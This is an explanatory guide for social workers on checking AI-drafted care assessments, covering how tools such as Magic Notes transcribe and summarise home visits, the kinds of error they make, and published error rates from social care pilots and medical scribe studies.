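# Checking AI-drafted care assessments: what a social worker should verify before relying on a summary

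## How AI tools draft care assessments and summaries

A care assessment is a formal inquiry into what help an adult, a child or an unpaid carer needs, and the term also refers to the document that reports it. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires councils to assess any adult who appears to need care and support. The Children Act 1989 requires them to safeguard children in need, which they do partly through assessments. A social worker usually carries out the assessment by visiting the person, talking to them and their relatives, and asking other professionals what they know. The council uses the document to decide whether an adult qualifies for help and how much, which might mean a few hours of home care a week or a place in a residential home. A child's assessment can lead to a support plan, or to a court application to remove the child from the family.

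The document then joins the case record, the official file on a person, where managers, family courts and social workers who take over the case can read it for years. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), a survey of English councils, found that 49% had technology that lets approved local partners view care records. Only 5% let parents or carers view a child's record, and 4% let children or young people view their own. Some people ask for their file only as adults, when a mistake may have been in it for fifteen years.

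Until recently, social workers wrote care assessments and summaries from notes and memory. In many councils, an AI transcription tool now records a conversation, transcribes it, and drafts notes or an assessment from the transcript. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) describes 2025 as the year these tools took off in the public sector. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credits foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) with making speech recognition far more accurate and flexible.

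### From the recording to the case record

The process starts with an audio recording. Magic Notes, the best-known tool built for social work, comes from the British company Beam, which now sells it as Beam Notes. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2025), which sets out the product for public-sector buyers, describes a web application that runs on a phone, tablet or laptop and records conversations in person or online. Because the recording captures only sound, it misses a glance at a partner before answering, an empty fridge or a bed made up in the hallway, and no later step can recover these details. It also misses anything people say before the worker starts recording or while the recording is paused.

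Recording can also change the conversation. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute reported on 39 interviews, most of them with social workers, in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some interviewees had met children who were uncomfortable with a recorder in the room because of bad experiences in police interviews. If a child says less for this reason, the recording will contain less information, and the draft won't show why.

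Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. Newcastle City Council's public transparency record for Magic Notes lists a model called Deepgram for this job, with OpenAI's Whisper as the fallback. Names and specialist terms cause errors. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a Research in Practice report for the Department for Education, notes that transcription tools can have difficulty with jargon, though some products let a council load its own vocabulary.

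AI transcripts can also contain words that nobody spoke. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools use a language model to fill gaps left by poor audio and long silences. This makes the text more fluent but also raises the risk of fabrication. A statement that nothing in the source supports is usually called a hallucination, or more plainly, "invented content". Lefley's warning is about some tools, so a council can ask its supplier whether its own tool fills gaps this way.

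The software also has to work out who said what. Beam's *Magic Notes*, a listing on the government's online marketplace, advertises automatic detection of different speakers and easy editing of names. Two sisters with similar voices, or three people talking at once, make this harder. "I can't cope with him at night" means something different from a wife than from a paid carer, so the summary can mislead if it records the words correctly but attributes them to the wrong person.

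The result is the transcript, the word-for-word text of the recording. It loses the tone of voice that the audio captured, so if someone says "I'm fine" through tears, the transcript shows only the words.

Most of the shortening happens when a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to generate human-like language, reduces an hour of talk, perhaps 9,000 words, to a summary of a page or two. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes*, a notice to residents, explains that built-in prompts agreed with the council pick out the "relevant" parts of a conversation, depending on the kind of meeting, and produce a summary and a list of actions. The model sets the text out in a template that matches the council's forms. Someone has therefore decided what counts as relevant before the visit. A worker who selects the wrong meeting type gets the wrong set of prompts,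 which is why Beam's training covers this choice.

When an AI tool condenses its source material into a summary, it may omit something that matters to the decision. It may also invent content to fill a template section such as "nutrition" when nobody mentioned food.

At the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a built-in typist and stressed that his council does not ask it to analyse anything. The comparison seems right for the transcript but fits the summary less well, because the tool chooses what to include in a summary, whereas a typist types everything.

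The practitioner then checks and corrects the draft before anyone relies on it. Beam prompts users to do this by typing into the summary or giving instructions in an AI chat window. The company says common changes are correcting the spelling of a name throughout, adding or cutting detail, and reformatting the whole text. A chat instruction makes the model generate new text, so a worker who checks a draft and then asks for a different layout may end up with text they haven't checked. Beam also offers citations throughout the summary, but a council has to switch them on for each template. Review ends with sign-off, which records that a named practitioner has adopted the text as their own.

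Finally, the worker copies the text and pastes it into the council's case system. Beam presents the lack of an automatic link as a way of keeping a human involved, and Morgan describes the same routine in Dumfries and Galloway, where staff must edit and take responsibility for every note before copying it across. However, a later reader can't trace the pasted text to its source unless the worker has added a way to do so. "Source" here means anything a reader can check a summary against: the recording, the transcript, the worker's own notes, earlier records, or the person. Some of these may no longer be available. Beam leaves each organisation's retention policy to determine how long recordings are kept, while Lefley, in Hilborne's report, says that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard.

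### Four kinds of output

A single draft can mix transcript, summary, inference and recommendation, which need different checks. Suppose an older man tells a social worker, "I only do the stairs the once now, and I come down on my bottom." The transcript gives those words. A summary might read, "He uses the stairs once a day and comes down seated." An inference goes beyond what anyone said or saw, such as "His mobility is declining and he is at high risk of falls." A recommendation proposes what to do, such as "Refer to occupational therapy for a stairlift."

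A social worker can check the transcript against the recording, and most of the summary against the transcript. Here, the transcript shows that the man said "the once", which the draft changed to "once a day". Neither is enough to establish whether his risk of falling is high, because that judgement needs reasons and a trained person to weigh them. A list of actions may mix what people agreed to do with what the software suggested. "Social worker to ring the GP on Monday" reports an agreement if the social worker promised aloud to do it, but otherwise it is the software's suggestion worded as an agreement.

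A tool intended only to transcribe and summarise can still influence care decisions. Newcastle City Council states that the models in its tool do only these two tasks and play no part in decisions. But a summary can include a phrase like "high risk of falls" even if nobody asked for a risk assessment, and the person deciding whether to provide a stairlift will read it.

### A conversation attended and a file unread

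The tools described so far draft from conversations the worker attended. Beam also sells Magic Reports, now part of Beam Notes, which drafts from files. The user picks a report template, adds any number of documents, recordings or pieces of pasted text, and receives a draft. The standard templates include children and families assessments and best interests assessments, which help determine whether a care home or hospital may deprive someone of their liberty. According to Research in Practice, generative AI can use a council's existing records to produce documents such as chronologies, letters and care plans.

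A summary of a visit and a summary of uploaded case notes look alike on screen, but a social worker who attended the visit can check the draft against memory. If it leaves out a grandmother's remark about a locked bedroom door, the worker may notice. Someone who uploads eleven years of case notes and reads only a three-page summary can't notice what is missing from files they have never opened. The model may also have drawn on an old allegation that a later document withdrew. Beam keeps the original files with the report and lets users run what it calls Source Checks, which should help them verify sentences that are in the draft. Finding omissions means starting from the files.

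Managers, later social workers and judges are nearly always in the second position, even when the draft began as a conversation, because they were not present for it.

### Who uses the tools, and why

Estimates of adoption vary by source. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reported that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. The tool is probably Magic Notes, since no other dedicated product seems to be used that widely. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, gives higher figures. It claims over 130 UK local authorities on its adult social care page, and two thirds of local authority social work teams in *Why we’re making the change*, its notice of the product's new name.

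The best independent numbers come from a Local Government Association survey of children's services in November 2025, which 110 of 151 English authorities answered. Of these, 79% used AI for some task. Among those users, 95% had Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, 53% had Magic Notes, and 10% had Minute, which appears to be the government's own transcription tool. The Copilot figure needs care because it includes any use, even drafting an email. The Magic Notes figure equals about 46 councils, or 42% of those that replied.

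Not all staff use the tools their council buys. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 people on Magic Notes and had 300 regular users by February 2026. Morgan made the training compulsory but let staff choose whether to use the tool.

Some social workers use AI without their employer's approval. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises research that the regulator commissioned in spring 2025. Of 155 social workers who answered a survey, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer and 24% had used generative AI without it. Focus group participants mentioned colleagues putting personal information into publicly available chatbots. The sample is small and the figures are old for this field, so the share today could be well above or below a quarter. Rules differ between employers. In the Local Government Association's survey, 35% of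 authorities permitted AI tools on work devices, 39% allowed them only for a clear service need, and 1% banned them. National guidance covering both children's and adult social care arrived only in November 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

The time social workers spend on paperwork helps explain the demand for these tools. Research in Practice cites a British Association of Social Workers survey of 350 practitioners, who worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. The association was campaigning for more direct contact when it published those numbers, but Parker gives a similar share for direct contact, around 20% of the week. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews spoke of finishing at five for the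 first time in years. Several said they listened better without a laptop between them and the family, and some neurodivergent workers found the job more manageable.

Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, describes a national survey in which many American social workers reported already using AI to speed up documentation.

Councils have the same reasons and a financial one. Dumfries and Galloway turned to the software after finding that it could afford more administrators only by cutting front-line posts. Morgan insists that the aim was never to save money, and adds that other areas have used the freed time to give social workers more cases. Eichler (2026) reported in November, in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, that Worcestershire County Council faces a £98 million budget gap and is consulting on removing 22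 full-time posts from children's and adult social care, with AI taking on the administrative work. The council expects Beam Notes to free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. The union Unison calls the posts critical to safeguarding, while the council's deputy leader says that the purpose is to transform services, not to remove staff. If the posts go, social workers will have to spend some of the freed time on work their colleagues used to do, and checking drafts will compete with that work for time.

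## What an accurate summary requires and how drafts fall short

Knowing what an accurate draft looks like helps a social worker check one. Accuracy has at least four requirements, and a draft can meet one while failing another.

An accurate summary meets four tests: support, completeness, attribution and strength. Support means that something in the source backs every statement in the draft. Completeness means that nothing bearing on the decision is missing. Attribution means that the draft ties each statement to the right speaker, person and date. Strength means that each claim keeps the force it had in the source, so "sometimes" stays in and "she thinks" doesn't turn into a fact. These invented pairs show how a draft can pass one test and fail another.

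| What someone said | What the draft has | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hall: "My son does my shopping on Fridays." | "Her son shops for her on Fridays and she eats well." | Complete, with the right person and day | Support: nobody mentioned how she eats |
| Mrs Hall: "I cook for myself, but I've left the gas on twice this month." | "She cooks for herself." | True, and close to her own words | Completeness: the gas has gone |
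| Her daughter: "I fell in March and I've been nervous on the stairs since." | "Mrs Hall fell in March and has been nervous on the stairs since." | The events and the month match the recording | Attribution: the daughter fell |
| Mr Hall's wife: "I think he skips his tablets sometimes." | "His wife reports that he skips his tablets." | Right speaker, right person | Strength: "think" and "sometimes" have gone |

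The tests overlap a little. Strictly, nothing supports the claim that Mrs Hall fell, so that draft also fails the support test. Attribution still needs its own test because a worker who searches the transcript for "fell in March" will find the words and may tick the sentence off.

Automated checkers can also fail to distinguish between kinds of error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools that write doctors' notes, cites a UK medicines regulator's testing programme in which an AI model marked artificial radiology summaries. The model grouped omissions with unsupported statements, while radiologists treated them as different faults.

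None of the four tests shows that what a person said was true. If a man says he eats three meals a day but his fridge is empty, an accurate summary of the conversation records what he said, and the worker has to add that the fridge was empty. A one-page summary of an hour's conversation has to leave out most of what people said, and a missing detail counts as an omission only if it matters to the decision. Nobody can judge whether a summary is complete without knowing what the council is about to decide.

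### Kinds of error

The most detailed catalogues of errors come from medicine, where "AI scribes" do much the same job as the transcription tools in social work. Fox and colleagues used three commercial scribes to write notes on 142 consultations, none with a real patient, and sorted the errors in the resulting 565 notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at a Californian health system about why they correct AI-drafted notes.

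The closest evidence from a care setting is in *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026), which reports a trial of a prototype on 40 recordings of care workers talking with residents in Austrian nursing homes. All the summaries contained something useful for the care record, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content. Because this result groups inaccurate and irrelevant content together, it doesn't show how many summaries contained false statements.

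In what follows, the medical errors are real and the social care parallels are invented.

Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how medical scribes work, that speech recognition produces a sequence of words that fits both the sound and the statistical patterns in earlier data. A misheard word therefore tends to be replaced by another plausible one. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet. A doctor might suggest either for itchy skin, so a reader has no reason to question the sentence. In a care assessment, "the carers stay fifteen minutes" could become "fifty minutes", which more than triples the help the person appears to get.

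Some of the stranger errors come from attributing information to the wrong person. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another draft included a discussion of somebody else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to talk about. Home visits are often interrupted in similar ways, such as when a neighbour drops in or a sister phones.

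A draft can also attribute the professional's words to the client. Kuhn warns that a clinician's question may reappear as the patient's statement. A social worker who asks "Are you frightened of him?" and gets a shrug could find "She is frightened of him" in the draft. One clinician in Guo and colleagues' study had seen the clinician's own diagnosis appear "as if the patient said it". Similarly, a social worker might wonder aloud whether a man is lonely, and the draft might say that he complained of loneliness.

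Drafts can also get dates wrong. In Fox and colleagues' material, a patient said that a pain "started yesterday", and the note gave a calendar date in August 2026 because the tool had counted back from the day the researchers ran the consultation through it. Whether a social work tool would do the same with a recording processed three days late probably depends on the product, but a date that nobody said aloud is worth checking.

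Adding or dropping a negation reverses a sentence's meaning. One patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note listed both as denied. Kuhn describes the opposite error, in which a symptom the patient denied is recorded as present. If a draft drops "never" from "He's never hit the children", the mistake could start a child protection inquiry.

Drafts also mix up past, present and planned events. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done in the clinic that day. If "we'll get a grab rail put in" becomes "grab rail fitted", a manager reading the file will think the bathroom is safer than it is.

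Drafts can also miss corrections, for the same reason. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the three products recorded the splint as applied. This is only one consultation, but clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study had noticed a similar problem, that a draft might keep the first version of a patient's story unless someone restated the correction for the record. People describing a bad year to a social worker often correct themselves, so the same problem may well occur in care assessments.

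Many of the same clinicians were bothered by drafts that sounded more certain than they had been. One would say "possibly" and find a definite diagnosis in the draft. Another found that the draft recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Fox and colleagues found a choice between two antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions. A social worker who says "we could look at a day centre, or maybe a befriender" might find both services listed as arranged.

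Drafts can also understate, and a reviewer who watches only for exaggeration would miss those errors. One doctor said sudden weight gain was a warning sign that called for urgent contact, but the note put it with the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

Invented content often appears where the recording has a gap. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note said the patient was allergic to aspirin. A hospital relying on that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes in this study had no access to patient records, so a tool with access should make fewer mistakes about names. The lack of records does less to explain why the scribes filled gaps with specific details instead of writing "inaudible".

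Some details that an AI tool invents would matter more in social care than in a clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) describes a trial in outpatient clinics where staff reported that a listening scribe's notes included living arrangements nobody had discussed. "Lives with her daughter" is background in most medical notes, but in a care assessment it suggests that somebody is there at night.

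Templates may also cause errors. Two of the three products in Fox and colleagues' study wrote physical examination findings for telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the doctor had said aloud that an examination would normally come at that point but wasn't possible. A heading for examination findings seems a likely cause, though the study doesn't test this. After a telephone assessment, a council form with a "home environment" section could similarly lead the AI to describe a home that nobody had visited.

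Stock phrases can carry over in the same way. Even a routine line such as "I explained how to make a complaint" is a claim that this happened. In one medical note, a question about whether an earlier doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin was recorded as advice given to the patient that day.

A template can also cause omissions. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. This happened with both of the product's templates, and Fox and colleagues attributed it to the note format. A summary could omit a person's wishes just as reliably if the form has no place for them.

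Kuhn points out that omissions of this sort are hard to see because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing. Clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study often had to restore negative answers, where they had asked about a symptom and the patient had said no, but the draft recorded neither. In social work, a "no" can be important evidence. If a worker sees a woman alone, asks whether anyone at home has hurt her and hears that nobody has, the file should show both the question and the answer so that the next worker can tell she was asked.

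A draft can also mislead through emphasis, even when every sentence is accurate. A doctor in the outpatient trial complained that the tool had given too much weight to "the more minor problems" from a conversation that covered several. A summary with three paragraphs on a man's garden and one line on his falls might pass all four tests, but a busy manager would remember the garden and miss the falls.

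### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Social work has no catalogue of errors comparable to the medical ones. Its best-known evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's interview study *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care law, the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

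Accounts of the sample differ. *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, counts 39 social workers plus senior staff. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that the 39 also include experts from industry and universities, and managers who buy and evaluate the tools. Bruff worked on the study, so that version is more reliable, and it means that fewer than 39 of the interviews were with practising social workers.

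The most serious error social workers described was a false report of suicidal thoughts. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) quotes a social worker whose draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the person had "at no point" talked about it. The worker caught the sentence before it reached the council's system. Otherwise, it could have affected how every later worker approached that person, with nothing on the page to show it was false.

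Other errors did get through. One interviewee had seen a child's file that contained wrong names and somebody's talk about their cat because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. Bruff also described documents that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the conversation was about parents' intense arguments and the distress these caused the child. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes another worker who said that the AI-generated transcriptions often included "gibberish".

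Two different faults could explain such stories. If someone did chat about the cat, the tool transcribed the conversation correctly but the summary kept the wrong part, and a worker can restore the child's account from the transcript. If a child described a fight and the transcript has gibberish in its place, the speech recognition failed, and only the recording or the worker's memory can recover what the child said.

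Several social workers also disliked the drafts' "very academic and very formal" style. One said her tool's way of referring to children was "horrific", and she spent a lot of time correcting it. The four tests don't catch this problem, because a sentence can be entirely faithful to the source and still describe a child in words that the child would find cold when reading the file as an adult.

The interviews are good evidence that these errors happen. Parker describes the social workers as overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the technology, so they are unlikely to have made up faults. It is unclear how often the errors happen. Parker calls the sample small-scale, and Bruff said that it is currently difficult to give a frequency, partly because councils' own evaluations focus on time saved.

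In Bruff's account, none of the interviewees reported errors slipping through in their own work, but some had seen them in their colleagues' work. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but it seems at least as likely that people don't know about the errors they miss.

This also affects which kinds of error interviews can reveal. A social worker will remember a false sentence about suicide, but can't describe an omission that nobody noticed. That may be why most of the examples are of things that should not have been in the draft, whereas medical audits, which compare notes with transcripts, find many omissions.

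The study also doesn't show that the drafts are worse than the records they replaced. Parker accepts that the tools, if used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than an overworked social worker's own notes.

### How a missing phrase can change a decision

Leaving out a fact can do as much damage as inventing one, as the English rules on who qualifies for care show. *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015* set three conditions for an adult's needs. The needs must arise from or relate to a physical or mental impairment or illness. They must leave the adult unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, which include eating properly, keeping clean, getting dressed, using the home safely and keeping it fit to live in. That inability must also have, or be likely to have, a significant impact on the adult's well-being.

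"Unable" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers an adult who can't do the thing without help. It also covers an adult who can do it alone, if doing so:

- causes them significant pain, distress or anxiety
- endangers their health or safety, or someone else's, or is likely to
- takes significantly longer than would normally be expected.

Suppose a woman with arthritis tells a social worker, "I wash myself. It takes an hour and it hurts, but I do it." The draft reads, "She washes independently." This is true, it's about the right person, and she said it without hedging. But the draft leaves out the pain and the time washing takes, which are the facts that matter under the regulations.

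Suppose also that she can't do her housework without help and has no other difficulties on the list. By her own account, she is probably unable to achieve two outcomes, hygiene and a habitable home, so the council goes on to consider her well-being. The draft shows her unable to achieve just one, so she doesn't qualify. The council could turn her down because of the draft, even though nothing in it is false.

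Either fact might have been enough to save her case, because an hour is a long time to wash and significant pain counts by itself. A careful reader of a vaguer draft, such as "washes independently with some difficulty", would at least ask what the difficulty was, but couldn't tell from the draft whether it meant stiff fingers or an hour of pain.

The same thing can happen with danger. The older man in the earlier example comes down the stairs on his bottom, without help. "Manages the stairs" would be a fair description, but it would remove the reason to ask whether he can use his home safely.

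Lost qualifiers matter too, because many people's needs vary from day to day. Where needs fluctuate, the council must consider the adult's circumstances over whatever period it thinks necessary to establish the level of need accurately. If a draft shortens "I can dress myself most days, but not after a bad night" to "She can dress herself", the council has no reason to ask how many bad nights there are.

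Wales has a similar rule, but under *The Care and Support (Eligibility) (Wales) Regulations 2015*, pain, danger and delay count whether the person manages alone or with help from others. A Welsh draft that reads "washes with her daughter's help" therefore omits a relevant fact if washing hurts even with that help.

Unpaid carers in England have their own eligibility test, which changes what counts as an omission. Taking longer over a task doesn't count under this test, though pain, distress, anxiety and danger do. But a carer needs to show only one of the listed circumstances, together with a significant impact on well-being, and one of those circumstances is that the carer's health is deteriorating or at risk of it. If the woman's husband says, while making the tea, "I've not slept through since March," a summary of her needs could leave it out as small talk, even though it may be the most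 important thing said that afternoon for his own assessment.

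## How often transcripts and summaries are wrong

Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for an AI transcription tool used in social care. In February 2026, Parker wrote that the field had no independent, systematic evaluations and councils had no detailed information about how the tools compare on accuracy. Existing evaluations of individual pilots mostly report time saved and staff opinion.

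Councils are most likely to hear an accuracy figure of 96%. Kingston Council in London piloted Magic Notes with three social workers, then with more than ten. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, a case study of the pilot, reports that the team hoped for transcripts that were 85% accurate and got "96 per cent plus". It doesn't explain who checked the transcripts, how many they checked, or whether the percentage refers to words, sentences or something else. Beam's *How Kingston Council managed to grow caseloads without increasing workload* gives 96% as the accuracy of "transcripts and summaries", a broader claim than the case study's. If the figure does refer to words, an hour's conversation of 9,000 words would contain about 360 errors. Most would be harmless, but a single wrong word, such as "can" for "can't", would reverse the meaning of a sentence.

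Two larger pilots had outside evaluators. Beam commissioned researchers from the Alan Turing Institute to study a 2024 trial in Swindon, Barnet and Camden. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, the 91 staff gave an average rating of 4.26 out of 5, but some of the 11 people interviewed complained of misspelled names, repetition and assumptions about what a person needed. Staff could like the tool and still have to correct every draft. In Kent, the consultancy Unity Insights evaluated a pilot in which 29 staff recorded 169 hours of conversation. Beam's *From paperwork to people* quotes an occupational therapist there who found it "very easy to amend any errors", so there were some, but it doesn't give a number.

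### Error rates in clinical notes

The nearest measurements come from medicine. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes that the language model GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented content. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were relevant but missing from the notes.

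The notes had about nine omissions for every invention. The two percentages are often quoted side by side, which makes omissions look only a little over twice as common, but they are shares of different totals. An average note had almost four omissions, while fewer than half the notes can have had an invented sentence. The doctors classed 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. Because omissions were so much more common, there were still 286 major omissions and only 84 major inventions. A reviewer who only checked that every sentence in these notes was true would have missed most of the major errors.

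All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that develops this kind of software, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, some of which went badly. With one set of instructions, the model produced one major invention and ten major omissions across 25 notes. When the researchers had the same model extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions from the same number of consultations. In social care, the equivalent instructions are the prompts and templates that a council agrees with its supplier. Two councils using the same product could therefore have quite different error rates, and a new template needs its own check.

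Mock consultations may be easier to summarise than real ones. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors at a Californian health system to rate AI-drafted notes of their own appointments with real patients. Of the 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% had invented content, and 9.3% included real information from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person. About one draft in nineteen had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, which a care assessment is meant to record.

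These are probably undercounts. The doctors usually rated a draft about four hours after the appointment and relied on memory, so they would not have noticed if it left out something they had also forgotten. They had also volunteered to try the software, which may have made them more forgiving.

The most recent figures are from an audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, who produced most of their notes in August 2026 and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, so a fairer figure for some workplaces might leave out invented names, sexes and dates, which lowers it to 24.8%. The rate also varied by product, from 21% to 42% of notes, but the researchers warn against ranking the three because they didn't all receive the consultations in the same form.

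In this study, AI models counted the errors. One model proposed possible errors, two others tried to refute each one, and a third decided when those two disagreed. A doctor on the research team then checked 21 of the errors that survived and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 unmarked candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians thought all 13 were real errors. So the 31.3% figure is probably low by the standards of the people who sign such notes.

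How low the error rate is depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had a model review the possible errors in 115 of the notes again under a different standard. The first review dismissed a possible error if the note could be defended, while the second kept any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Neither figure is the true rate, but the second standard is closer to what a social worker does before sign-off. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers in this area, reports that published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in what counts as an error probably explain part of that range.

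A council that asks a supplier for an error rate should also ask how the supplier counted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England already requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes. Running the models for Fox and colleagues' whole audit cost about $530, less than a dollar a note. A council could afford that, but it would need data protection agreements before sending anyone's transcript to the companies that run the models.

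These percentages don't apply directly to care assessments, even though the tools work in much the same way. A care assessment can last an hour or more, often in a noisy home with relatives joining in. What matters is spread across ordinary talk about meals and sleep, whereas a GP consultation usually has one main complaint. I would guess that these differences raise the error rate, although the models have improved since GPT-4. The findings most likely to carry over are that omissions outnumber inventions and that the template makes a large difference.

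### Whose speech the software gets wrong

Asgari and colleagues gave the model finished transcripts, so their rates don't include speech recognition errors. A summary can repeat a wrong word from the transcript and look correct to anyone who checks it only against that transcript.

The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a 2026 test at the level of single words, found a rate of 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words. At that rate, an hour's talk would contain more than 900 errors, about 550 of them wrong words. This sounds worse than it is, because some tests count a dropped "um" or a tidied-up repetition as an error. A wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence is also easy for a checker to spot, so the main worry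 is wrong words that fit the sentence.

Word error rates also count an invented sentence as only a few extra words. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) measured inventions separately in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found them in about 1% of transcriptions. Of those, 38% contained something explicitly harmful, such as violence that nobody had mentioned. UMEVO's *AI transcription for social workers*, a supplier's blog that repeats these figures, adds that pauses and silences often trigger the inventions. The Pulitzer Center's *How I Teamed Up With Academics To Investigate Transcription Software* (2025) is a reporter's account of an Associated Press investigation that found whole invented paragraphs. Those results are for older versions of Whisper, which is only the fallback in Newcastle City Council's Magic Notes, so the 1% figure may be a poor guide to what social workers see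 today.

The link with pauses still matters because many people who need care speak slowly or stop to search for a word. Dementia, a stroke and some learning disabilities can cause this. In Kingston's pilot, transcripts were inaccurate for people with "low verbal skills or mental capacity", whose conversations had less detail or poorer audio. Beam later added features to handle background noise, and the council was still testing the tool with these groups when the case study was published.

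Accents and dialects also affect accuracy. Researchers have found that speech recognition accuracy differs by race, gender and dialect. These differences are hard to measure because dialects often have no standard spelling, so two careful transcribers may write the same sentence differently. A social worker in Newcastle or Glasgow will probably learn quickly which local words the software gets wrong.

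Background noise seems to make AI-drafted notes much worse. *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) summarises a study in which US Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five simulated appointments to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. According to NEJM Clinician, the speakers had accents in two of the recordings, another was noisy, and masks muffled the voices in one. The gap was widest for the noisy recording, where epocrates reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes. The clinicians heard the same audio, so people could still follow it. A television left on during a home visit may therefore make the draft worse than a social worker who followed the conversation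 easily would expect.

Group conversations, such as family meetings and case conferences, are also harder for AI tools to transcribe and summarise accurately. One practitioner in the Turing Institute's evaluation said that when colleagues used Magic Notes in meetings about several clients, it missed information that they couldn't recover by editing.

The risks with children and interpreted conversations are easier to describe than to measure. Speech-recognition models are probably trained mostly on adult speech, and a young child's half-finished sentences provide less context for identifying a word. With an interpreter, everything is said in two languages, and the interpreter says "I" when speaking for someone else. If the software transcribes only the English, the record contains the interpreter's version, and checking it against the English speech will not reveal a mistranslation. Parker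 listed other languages, accents, slang, illness and people talking over each other among what evaluations of these tools still had to test.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. For example, an average of 96% could mean 98% for four people in five and 88% for the fifth. The fifth person would have six times as many errors as each of the others, and in social care that may well be the person with the greatest needs. A council that wants to know how well a tool works should ask for results by group, or check the tool against some of its own recordings of people whose speech is hard to follow.

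### From one statement to a whole draft

A small error rate per statement can still mean that many drafts contain an error. If *p* is the chance that any one statement is wrong, the chance that it is right is 1 − *p*. For a draft with *n* statements, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

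1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1.5% of statements are wrong, a draft with 60 statements has about a 60% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the chance is still 26%.

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for care assessments, but the first is close to the 1.47% rate of invented sentences that Asgari and colleagues found. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) reports that AI-written clinical notes contained 36.9 separate claims on average. A full care assessment covers more ground than a clinic note, so 60 statements seems modest and 120 quite possible.

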